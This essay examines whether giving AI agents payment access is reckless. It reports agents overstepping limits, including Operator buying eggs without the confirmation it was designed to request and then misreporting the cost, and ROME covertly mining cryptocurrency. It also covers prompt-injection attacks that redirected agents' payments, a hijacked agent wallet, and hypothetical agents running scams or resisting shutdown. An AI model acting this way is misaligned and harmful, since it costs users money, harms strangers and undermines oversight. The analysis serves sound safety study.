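# Is it reckless to give AI agents money, and do spending limits make the practice seem acceptable?

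## What it means to give an AI agent money

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a tool that lets its AI agents pay merchants with a user's card. The user must approve every purchase. The tool was first available to Pro subscribers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

An **AI agent** is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying something, without a person dictating each step. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes the usual loop. The model generates an instruction, the software around it carries it out with a tool such as a browser or payment service, and the result goes back to the model, which generates the next instruction. If one of those tools can make payments, text generated by the model can trigger a transfer of money.

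Critics call it reckless to give AI agents money, meaning that the people who do so knowingly take a substantial risk they cannot justify. Some also argue that spending limits and approval screens help a dangerous practice spread by making it look acceptable. Defenders reply that agents will handle money whatever the critics say, and that access with controls is safer than access without them. In this dispute, "access to money" can mean any arrangement that lets an agent cause a payment, from proposing a purchase to holding the funds.

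### Five degrees of access

Suppose someone wants a desk lamp and is willing to spend about $60.

An agent has the least control over money when it only makes a **recommendation**. It compares lamps and names one, and the person pays on the shop's website. The agent affects spending only by influencing the person who pays. That influence already moves a lot of money. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of extra sales in 2025. The advice is often poor. When the card network Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. But when an agent only recommends, the person can reject a bad choice before paying for it.

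With **per-purchase approval**, the agent puts the lamp in the basket, fills in the address and waits for the person to confirm. In ChatGPT Wallet, for example, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Payment engineers call a record like this a mandate and often have the user sign it cryptographically.

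Under **delegated spending**, the person sets the terms in advance (things for the study, no more than $100 this month), and the agent buys the lamp without anyone reviewing the purchase first. The person still controls the account and can withdraw the permission. Mastercard's Agent Pay supports delegation on card networks. Zhang and colleagues describe a blockchain version, in which the owner of digital tokens names an approved spender and a maximum, and the token's software rejects any transfer above it.

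An agent has **custody** when it controls the keys or credentials that move the funds. If the owner loads $500 into a cryptocurrency wallet and gives the agent the private key, the secret number that signs payments, the agent can sign the $60 payment for the lamp and could just as easily spend the other $440. The balance is the only limit in a plain wallet, but a programmable wallet can also check each payment against a rule, such as a cap on total spending, before it goes through. An agent can also have custody without cryptocurrency. Someone who pastes a card number into a chat with an agent gives it a credential that works at most online shops.

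The last possibility is **ownership**. The money would belong to the agent, perhaps because the agent had earned it, and so would the lamp. No agent owns money under current US law. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* summarises an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, according to which an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability. Gamma Law expects courts to treat a payment that an agent makes under delegated authority as the user's own. The closest case to ownership is probably a company whose human owners tell an agent to spend the company's money as it judges best. The company still owns the money, but no person there decides where it goes.

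The degrees rank arrangements by how much control a person has given up, not by how much the person could lose. An agent with custody of $20 can lose only $20, but an agent that may spend $5,000 a month on a company card, within written and approved limits, can do far more damage. The word "wallet" doesn't indicate the degree. ChatGPT Wallet gives the agent no custody, while a crypto wallet whose key the agent holds gives it full custody.

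### How the money moves, and whether it can come back

A payment rail is a system that carries payments, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. The main difference between them here is what happens after a mistake.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. If the lamp arrives broken, or never arrives, the buyer can ask the bank that issued the card to take the money back from the merchant. This is called a chargeback, and the merchant can contest it. OpenAI says that purchases through its wallet keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes. These protections are less useful for the mistakes agents make. If the buyer approved the wrong lamp, the card network treats the purchase as valid, and the buyer has to hope that the shop takes returns.

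Anyone who gets hold of a card number can try to spend with it, so payment firms use tokens instead. After a ChatGPT Wallet user approves a purchase, the card network issues a substitute with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real details. Tokens can also carry limits. The merchant rules in OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describe a token that works once, up to a maximum amount and until a set expiry, so a thief would get little from it. The same document leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its payment provider.

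Some bank transfers are easier to reverse than others. In a direct debit, the merchant pulls money from the buyer's account, and the buyer's bank can usually reverse an unauthorised debit if the buyer complains in time. In a wire or instant transfer, the buyer sends the money. Once it arrives, the buyer's bank can ask for it back but generally cannot take it back.

Cryptocurrency moves on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central operator. Participants can add entries to it but cannot delete them. A **stablecoin** is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its price fixed, usually at one dollar, by holding reserves. Bitcoin and ether have no reserves backing a fixed price. A confirmed payment in any of these currencies is final unless the recipient chooses to send the money back. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, which sometimes saves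 a victim who notices quickly, but bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

Zhang and colleagues give the main reason for putting an agent on a blockchain, the payment rail with the least recourse. A card network handles every payment as a separate authorisation, which suits a single purchase such as a lamp but not an agent that makes hundreds of tiny payments during a task. On a blockchain, a data service can answer an agent's request with a price and an address, and the agent can resend the request with the payment attached. The x402 protocol works this way, with no checkout page and no person involved. Zhang and colleagues accept that blockchain settlement involves trade-offs in recourse and in who carries the risk. The rail that best suits an agent paying on its own is therefore also one where a wrong payment is hard to undo. This is a result of design more than bad luck, because chargebacks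 need the sort of intermediary that x402 removes.

The payment system and the agent's degree of access vary separately. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats* describes an app inside ChatGPT, from the payments company MoonPay, that fills in the asset, blockchain and amount for a cryptocurrency purchase. The user then confirms on MoonPay's own checkout page. The user approves each purchase, but the asset is hard to recover once it has been transferred. An agent with delegated spending on a Mastercard has more freedom over money that is easier to get back. Which is riskier depends on the amounts and on how carefully people read before they confirm.

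### Who offers agent payments, and how much people use them

By late 2026, most of the large consumer AI companies had an agent that could buy things. Figures for the week of November 23 to 29 come from Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count of the orders agents placed over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday season. Forter sells fraud prevention to online merchants and sees the orders that pass through its network.

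| Agent | Share of agent orders | How it checks out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | Fills in the store's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | Fills in the store's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | Commerce protocol |
| Instinct (a startup) | 6% | Fills in the store's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | Fills in the store's own pages |
| Google | 2% | Commerce protocol |

A commerce protocol is an agreed format in which the store hands its checkout to the agent. The other agents fill in the forms on the store's website, as a shopper would. These form-fillers accounted for 15% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of September 7 and 80% in the week of November 23. Much of the increase came from Muse, which Meta introduced in September and which had over half the orders by the end of November. The change matters for safeguards because a store may not realize that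 an agent is filling in its forms, whereas it would know if it had agreed a protocol with the agent's maker. Forter does not separate orders that a person confirmed from those that no one did, so we can't tell from the table how many were per-purchase approval and how many were delegated spending.

Payment companies also sell access. In July MoonPay announced PayBox, a wallet that people without technical skills can connect to ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude to book flights or shop on Amazon (Fortune, 2026). American Express, Mastercard and Visa all worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Wallet. Several large businesses, however, refuse agents. Steele (2026) reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced in the week ChatGPT Wallet launched that it would restrict agents' access. Constantin also lists the financial firms Schwab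 and JPMorgan.

The sums are small. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of every kind. The agent orders equal about 0.05% of that earlier total. If the average order on Stripe was close to the $218 that Forter found, $20 million would represent roughly 90,000 purchases.

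Forter reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is hard to interpret because Forter publishes no absolute counts, and growth from a base near zero looks large. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology". People are generally more cautious about AI when it has more access. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

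These figures cover retail shopping. They leave out company agents that pay suppliers and agents that trade cryptocurrency, whose individual payments may be much larger.

### Two questions that people run together

The dispute involves two questions. The recklessness question is whether giving AI agents access to money is reckless, which depends on the size of the risk, what the people running the agents know, and whether the benefits justify the risk. The spreading question is whether constraints on that access lead people to grant it more often, which depends on what they would have done if nobody had offered them a spending limit or an approval screen.

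A person can believe that giving AI agents money is reckless without believing that spending limits make the practice seem acceptable. A security engineer, for example, might think that no current agent should have access to a bank account, because text planted on a web page can make it act against its user. The same engineer might have watched colleagues give agents their card numbers long before anyone offered a safer way, and conclude that limits are worth having because they reduce losses for people who would have gone ahead anyway, without drawing in new users.

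The opposite pair of answers is at least as common, and the payments industry's business plan more or less depends on it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) quotes Mastercard's Sherri Haymond as saying at the launch that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass" the trust built into payments. Companies build safeguards partly so that more people will feel able to use the product. An executive who believes this agrees with the critics that safeguards spread the practice, but welcomes the spread.

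The two questions are related, because objecting that spending limits help spread agent payments makes sense only if you already think the practice is bad enough to discourage. But evidence that settles one question may not help answer the other. A thousand stolen wallets would not show that spending limits had attracted a single user, and even if every user in a survey said the limits had persuaded them, that would not show that anyone had been reckless.

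The answers to both questions also depend on how much access the agent has, which people often leave unstated when they argue about them. Coverage of ChatGPT Wallet, for example, suggests different degrees of access. OpenAI describes a security check on every purchase. Wahba, writing two weeks after the launch, describes agents that pay "based on the limits a human customer sets", which is delegated spending. The headline of Bonk (2026), *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, suggests something closer to custody. Users add a card to the wallet, but the agent never receives the card number and cannot pay until the user approves.

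Some of the confusion comes from treating current and future agent payments as the same thing. OpenAI says it expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within set limits, in a passage that Steele quotes. Somebody who objects to ChatGPT Wallet may be objecting to where it is heading. That is reasonable, but it is a prediction about delegated spending and needs its own evidence. Defenders can make a similar mistake. "You approve every purchase, so agent payments are safe" is an argument about approval, and it no longer holds once approval becomes optional. Critics make the reverse mistake when they go from "a stranger tricked an agent into emptying its crypto wallet" to "nobody should let an agent fill a shopping basket". They are applying evidence about an agent that holds money and makes final payments to one that needs approval for each purchase and whose payments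 a bank may be able to reverse.

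## The argument that it is reckless

People often use "reckless" to mean just "very risky", but US criminal law has a narrower definition that makes the charge against agent payments easier to test. Under the *Model Penal Code*, which many states have drawn on in writing their criminal statutes, a reckless person is one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of some harm. Ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

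A negligent person runs the same kind of risk without noticing it, but should have noticed. For example, text planted on a web page can make an agent act against its user, an attack called **prompt injection**. Someone who has read about this attack and still pastes a card number into an agent may be reckless, while someone who does so without having heard of it is at most negligent.

Some people knowingly take large risks without being reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains the state's version of the definition of recklessness, quotes an example from the Reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting the Model Penal Code. A surgeon performs an operation that will probably kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon's purpose justifies the risk. The Reporter also admitted that no formula can settle which risks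 are unjustifiable. Jurors have to weigh the degree of risk, the purpose and what the person knew, then decide whether to condemn the conduct.

Few critics of agent payments are accusing anyone of a crime, so they don't need to meet the full legal standard. But their charge has the same structure:

1. Giving an AI agent access to money creates a substantial risk of harm.
2. The people who give it access are aware of the risk.
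3. The benefits do not justify the risk.

Without the second premise, critics can allege negligence at most, and without the third, they are describing ordinary risk-taking. They also need to specify the harm, because the Code ties recklessness to a particular result. The user might lose money, the agent might harm strangers, or an AI with bad goals might build up resources that people later struggle to take back. A payment can be reckless with respect to one of these harms and safe with respect to another.

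### How large the risk is

If an agent with a payment tool misreads a price, it may spend the user's money, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake only gives a wrong answer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "action amplification", in which a small error in reasoning becomes a change in the world, sometimes an irreversible one. They think prompt injection reveals a problem deeper than a software bug: AI systems do not reliably distinguish the material they read from the instructions they should follow. Shopping agents are especially exposed because they have to read pages written by strangers to compare products.

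Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, that the risk to people grows with the control they cede to an agent. They rank systems on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; at the fourth, it decides whether to keep going; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They then assess how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Greater autonomy can improve efficiency and helpfulness, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy.

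Mitchell and colleagues gave two examples involving money in early 2025. An agent connected to a bank account for convenient shopping could drain the account. An agent that operates a computer through the screen, as a person would, could use stored card details without setting off any warning. They noted that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things autonomously because of the risk of drained accounts. Companies have since become less cautious, and Mastercard, for example, now supports delegated spending.

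The argument supports the case against agent payments less than its title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, and ChatGPT Wallet, which requires approval for every purchase, seems to fit that description. Their scale also measures control over a program rather than over money. A simple trading bot with the private key to a large crypto wallet can lose everything in it, while an agent that writes its own code but has no means of payment cannot spend anything directly. A ranking can show that one level is riskier than another, but not that the risk is substantial.

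To judge whether the practice is reckless, we need amounts and probabilities. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each month of sending its whole balance to a thief, and the owner can usually recover half. The expected monthly loss is 10 cents on a balance of $20 and $250 on a balance of $50,000. The 1% is invented, but the comparison holds whatever the true figure is. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone other than the owner.

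### Why cryptocurrency might be different

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) is mainly about harm to other people. A **smart contract** is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met. In the paper's running example, an operator gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme and defrauds the people who put money in.

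Marino and Juels rely on four properties of blockchains. The first is sovereignty, which means that no bank or government controls the system, so usually nobody can halt a payment or freeze an account. Immutability means that ordinarily nobody can erase a transaction or alter a smart contract once it is on the ledger, not even the contract's author. Pseudonymity means that balances belong to addresses, which are strings of characters, rather than to named people. Finally, smart contracts allow "trustless" transactions, in which a buyer and seller who have no reason to trust each other can trade because the code pays the seller once the terms are met.

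They derive three new kinds of harm from these properties. The first, which they call **autonomy**, is that people cannot easily stop or reverse what the agent does. The pyramid scheme would stay on the blockchain and might keep attracting victims even after someone had shut down the agent. Some of the harm could occur away from the blockchain, for instance if an agent used cryptocurrency to bribe a politician. Some could begin with lawful activity, such as trading cryptocurrency to raise money for the computers the agent needed for a cyberattack.

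**Anonymity** is the difficulty of tracing harm to a particular agent. Investigators might find the pyramid scheme without finding the agent behind it, which could then start another. They might not even realize an AI was involved, which would make it hard for researchers to measure how common the problem was.

**Automaticity** makes it easier to recruit accomplices. Criminals have trouble hiring one another because they can't go to court if a partner refuses to pay, and a smart contract removes that obstacle by guaranteeing payment. Marino and Juels extend their example to an agent that bets on the deaths of politicians in a prediction market, then publishes a smart contract offering a bounty for killing them. The people who claimed the bounty, and an honest supplier who sold the agent computing power, might not know that they were working for an AI.

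Marino and Juels also argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a **dangerous capability**, the term AI evaluators use for an ability that suggests a model could cause great harm. Evaluators already count acquiring resources as a dangerous capability, and some have tested whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. An agent can use cryptocurrency to buy stolen passwords, weapons, or servers to run copies of itself. Marino and Juels want developers to test every agent for this ability before release, including agents that have no wallet, because an agent might learn to use one on its own.

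This last argument doesn't really depend on blockchains, because dollars buy servers too. But software can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification, whereas a bank has to find out who its customer is. The argument also fails to distinguish having money from being able to get it. A model's ability to earn money is worrying whether or not anyone gives it a wallet, but giving a model $20 in bitcoin doesn't show that it can acquire more.

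The three kinds of harm depend on blockchains. Marino and Juels say that they do not arise when agents have access to ordinary currency, so their paper does little to support an objection to giving an agent a credit card. They may overstate the difference, since wire transfers are also hard to reverse and criminals launder large sums in dollars. Still, a bank can close an account, and a court can usually find out who owned it.

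Marino and Juels accept that several checks on cryptocurrency would make the harms milder. People often have to convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money at an exchange, which can identify them and block the transaction. Stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, and investigators can sometimes use the public ledger to work out who owns an address. The Ethereum blockchain has rolled back transactions at least once, and programmers can build escape hatches into smart contracts. Marino and Juels also accept that fears about AI error, misuse and misalignment may be overblown, or that researchers may solve the underlying problems. To the objection that people already commit these crypto crimes, they reply that agents can operate at scale, tend to err or be misaligned, and may pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. The point about scale is stronger than the point about error, since human criminals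 also make mistakes.

Marino and Juels make a good case that some of these harms would be hard to undo. They do not estimate how likely the harms are or conclude that people should never give agents cryptocurrency. They call for research on how to test agents, monitor them and shut down harmful smart contracts.

### Money is useful for almost any goal

A broader worry, which applies to dollars as much as to bitcoin, comes from the theory of AI risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines **instrumental convergence** as roughly the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals. Acquiring resources is a standard example. An AI could use money to cure a disease, win a chess tournament or make paperclips, so we might expect it to seek money even if we know nothing else about what it wants. Money will also help a misaligned AI pursue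 goals its developers did not intend.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money is useful for many goals but denies that an agent will therefore sacrifice everything else it values to get it. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, someone would have to show that AIs will care so little about anything else that they'd disempower humanity to gain power. Slight misalignment isn't enough, since an AI that valued people drinking green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but hardly a threat.

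Thorstad offers a test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as evidence that AI systems can weigh several aims at once. Thorstad told the model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model with tools and a budget may not act as it says it would in a chat.

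Thorstad argues against predictions of human disempowerment, but a critic of agent payments can rely on a much weaker claim. An agent would only have to give slightly too much weight to its budget, or slightly too little to honesty, to cheat a supplier. But this weaker claim also supports a weaker conclusion. Employers face the same problem with new staff, and they usually respond by supervising them rather than keeping them away from money altogether.

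### What the people responsible know

The companies that sell agent payments plainly know about some of the risks. Those that put a security check on every purchase have presumably considered what could happen without one. Researchers demonstrated prompt injection against real applications in 2023, and Kasneci and Kasneci cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those who have since discussed the weakness.

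What users know is less clear. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance is warranted. Someone who has watched an agent make forty correct purchases will probably check the forty-first less carefully, and serious failures may be too rare to correct the habit. They present calibration debt as a concept, not a measured effect. If they're right, a user can start by knowingly accepting a risk and later stop thinking about it, which looks more like negligence than recklessness.

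In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024), a professor of law and economics, considers an AI agent that controls a bank account and has been told to make a million dollars. If it cheats someone, the victim could try to sue the person who started it. But the law mostly holds people responsible for what they should have known to avoid, and an AI agent can behave in ways too strange for anyone to have foreseen.

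This defence is good when the failure is bizarre but poor when the cause is prompt injection, because a person can know that agents sometimes obey planted text without knowing which web page will contain it. Someone who gives an agent a large sum and very loose instructions also knows that its behaviour is hard to predict, and may be reckless for that reason. Hadfield would require agents to register, as companies do, with a named person or business legally responsible for each one, but doesn't propose keeping them away from money. Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually have to let victims sue the agent itself.

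### Whether the benefits justify the risk

The surgeon's defence fails for most shopping because a safer option is available. The agent can find the lamp, and the person can approve the payment. Letting the agent pay too saves perhaps half a minute, and that saving, not the whole value of having an agent, has to justify the extra risk. Mitchell and colleagues argue similarly about full autonomy, the top of their scale, where they find no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms.

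However, requiring approval for each purchase is not always practical. An agent that buys data hundreds of times during a task, for a fraction of a cent each time, can't stop to ask about every purchase, so the user realistically has to either delegate the spending or not do the task that way. Delegation might also offer independence as well as convenience to someone whose disability makes checkout pages hard to use.

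The charge of recklessness is also stronger when the money belongs to customers, or when the likely victims are strangers who never agreed to deal with an agent. People are generally free to take silly risks with $20 of their own, and calling them reckless for it would be odd.

### The case for letting AIs own property

Some people think that giving AIs money could eventually make them safer to live with. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let advanced AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, not the shopping agents of 2026.

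Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If a capable AI has goals that the company does not share, the company has a reason to turn it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs, where the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
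| Humans leave AIs alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. They would both have got 3,000 by leaving each other alone.

Trade can give humans and AIs a reason not to attack each other. Suppose that an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and that deals like this are worth 3 to each side. A successful attack would gain 5,000 but end the trading, and after 1,667 deals each side would have gained more than that. An AI has a reason to trade only if it can enforce the deal and keep what it earns, which is why Salib and Goldstein include the right to hold currency.

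This simple model leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. With discounting, even an unlimited number of deals may not be enough, though Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. If each deal is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, the total approaches a ceiling. With their numbers, that ceiling exceeds 5,000 only if each deal is worth more than 99.94% of the last. At one deal a day, that means discounting the future by less than about 20% a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would not meet this condition, although more frequent deals would make it easier to meet. Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a mutual attack because, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking.

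Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that wealth would make AIs more powerful. They reply that the effect of property rights depends on how powerful an AI already is. A high-power AI could defeat humanity with almost no losses, so property rights would make no difference. People could control a low-power AI whether or not it had money. Rights matter for AIs in between, which would pose a real threat but would also suffer in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein think trade with these AIs would replace a fight that was otherwise almost certain, unless an AI used its earnings to become a high-power one.

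To prevent that, they would forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own capabilities without human oversight. AIs might also have to tell regulators how they used their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to have comprehensive privacy.

This reply has at least two problems. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI which needed only some extra money to become dangerous was probably never low-power, since it could have got the money by persuading people to help it. This makes their claim about low-power AIs nearly true by definition. The duties are also hard to enforce against the AIs that matter most. An AI that could gain by secretly buying political influence would have a reason to break the rule, just as it had a reason to resist being turned off.

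Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* also makes an economic case for the same rights, arguing that property and contract rights for AGIs would lay the groundwork for better economic outcomes once AI workers are common. None of this justifies giving a present-day agent a private key. The AIs that Salib and Goldstein describe would own property under close supervision, whereas Marino and Juels fear wallets that nobody can trace or freeze. Someone could consistently favour property rights for future AIs while thinking it reckless to give today's agents custody of cryptocurrency.

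### Three cases

An owner who gives an agent a prepaid card with $20 on it each week to buy groceries isn't being reckless, at least with money. The agent might buy the wrong food or fall for a fake shop, but even if it lost the money every week, the owner would lose about $1,040 in a year, and would surely stop long before then. The owner also knows the risk and bears nearly all of it. It is more worrying if the agent orders food containing nuts for a household with an allergy, and the small budget doesn't reduce that risk.

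Suppose a firm lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent handles 400 invoices a month averaging $3,000 each. It would pay out $1.2 million a month, much of it by bank transfers that the firm may be unable to recall. A criminal could send an invoice that looks genuine but has different bank details. The risk is substantial, and any competent finance department knows about it, because criminals use the same trick on human clerks.

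Whether the firm is reckless therefore depends on how it uses the agent. A careful firm phones a supplier before paying into a new account. The agent may be no riskier than the clerk if the firm keeps that check. But a firm that drops the check because the agent seems reliable is departing from a standard it already knew, which makes the charge of recklessness plausible. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend that, for agents in general, low-risk actions be automated, medium-risk ones be confirmed by a person, and high-risk ones be verified through an independent channel.

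The third case is an AI agent that controls its own crypto wallet. An operator gives the agent the private key and $500, tells it to make as much money as possible, and runs it on a decentralized network so that nobody can easily turn it off. The $500 limits the operator's losses, but other people could lose far more if the agent ran a scam. The operator has made mistakes hard to stop for the sake of profit or curiosity. An operator who understood these risks would have a hard time rebutting the charge of recklessness. The main uncertainty is how likely such an agent is to hurt anyone, since it might just make bad trades until the $500 was gone. The charge would be much weaker if the operator kept a way to shut the agent down and told it only to buy data for a particular task.

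## What has happened when agents handled money

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, tried something similar to the last of those cases with a hundred times the money. He gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Within three days the agent had sent a stranger tokens that some news sites valued at $441,000.

The cause of a loss like this matters as much as its size, because a memory fault, a thief, and an agent that pursues money on its own initiative each require a different remedy. Of the three, only thieves try harder as the sums grow.

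### Mistakes

Strangers had created a cryptocurrency named after Lobstar Wilde and assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. It began sending small amounts to people on the social network X who asked for help. On February 22, a user wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, for treatment. According to Chloe (2026), in *“Uncle was pinched by a lobster” tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, the agent sent all 52,439,283 of its tokens.

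SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises the explanation Pash later published. The agent's software crashed because a tool's name was too long. After the restart, the agent could still read its saved notes, including those about its personality, but it had lost the conversation that showed what was in the wallet. It bought a few tokens to give away. When it checked its balance, it mistook the 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought and sent them all.

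Chloe also reports a rival theory, that the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point by three places. Since the transfer emptied the wallet of these tokens, this theory requires the agent's entire holding to have been, by coincidence, a thousand times the intended gift. Pash's account explains the empty wallet without that coincidence. Pash also says that the user's message was not a prompt injection. The agent was already giving tokens to people with similar stories, and its mistake was sending the wrong amount.

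Almost every figure in the coverage is uncertain. SolanaFloor puts the intended gift at $300 to $320, about what 4 SOL was worth, while the agent's own post gave it as $4, perhaps because the agent confused SOL with dollars. The crypto news site HodlFM valued the tokens at $441,788, but *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) and the news site ForkLog both put them at about $250,000. These are paper values, the token's price multiplied by 52 million, and the price of a coin a few days old can change a lot within hours.

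The stranger sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for 5% of the supply. That is the best estimate of the loss, but it may be too high, since the publicity brought in trading fees and the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. An agent that made the same mistake with $441,000 in stablecoins would have lost the full amount.

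Another well-known mistake cost $31.43. In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to Fowler's account, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It then went to the grocery service Instacart, where Fowler had logged it in to an account with a saved card, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to the $31.43 recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator told Fowler it had spent $19.68.

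Fowler had not asked Operator to buy anything, and OpenAI had designed it to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that this wasn't the only time. The loss was trivial, but the failure may be more relevant to ordinary users than Lobstar Wilde's, because Pash deliberately built an agent with few restrictions, while Fowler was using a mainstream product that was supposed to ask first. He had not realised that logging in to a grocery site also gave the agent access to a card.

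### Manipulation

AIxbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether in March 2025, worth about $106,000 at the time. The agent's maintainer said that an attacker had broken into the dashboard its operators used to control it and had sent it instructions from there. By this account, the attacker didn't have to talk the agent out of its money, because the instructions came through the operators' own channel. A thief with the password to a company's bank account could do much the same, though the bank might question the payment or manage to recall it.

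In the clearest case of persuasion, Anthropic, which develops Claude, let Wall Street Journal reporters take over an AI-run vending business to look for weaknesses. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The loss came to hundreds of dollars.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where agents for 100 customers ordered from agents for 300 businesses. Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents. Under prompt injection, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent every payment to the manipulator, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the test. Even without manipulation, the agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than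 by offering something better.

Even for the models with a 100% attack success rate, a user's risk depends on how often the agent meets an attack. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one web page in 10,000 contains an attack, and that an agent reads 20 pages before each purchase. An agent that always fell for attacks would lose the payment on about 0.2% of purchases. The true share of pages with attacks is unknown, but it would probably rise if agents controlled more money, because attacks would be more profitable.

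### Agents that went after money, and agents that refused it

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an experimental agent called ROME when the company's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. They traced the traffic to the agent, which had diverted some of the servers' processors to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing computation for a blockchain in return for new coins. The agent had also opened a connection to a computer outside the system. None of its tasks mentioned or required mining.

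This is the best real example of an agent trying to acquire money without being told to, but it isn't strong evidence that agents want money. The researchers were training the agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and those that earn a reward are strengthened. Models also learn from text about people who hijack servers to mine coins, so the agent may have repeated a familiar pattern with no plan for the proceeds. The case does support Marino and Juels's recommendation to test agents that have no wallet, because this agent used the computing power Alibaba had given it in a way that could have produced money.

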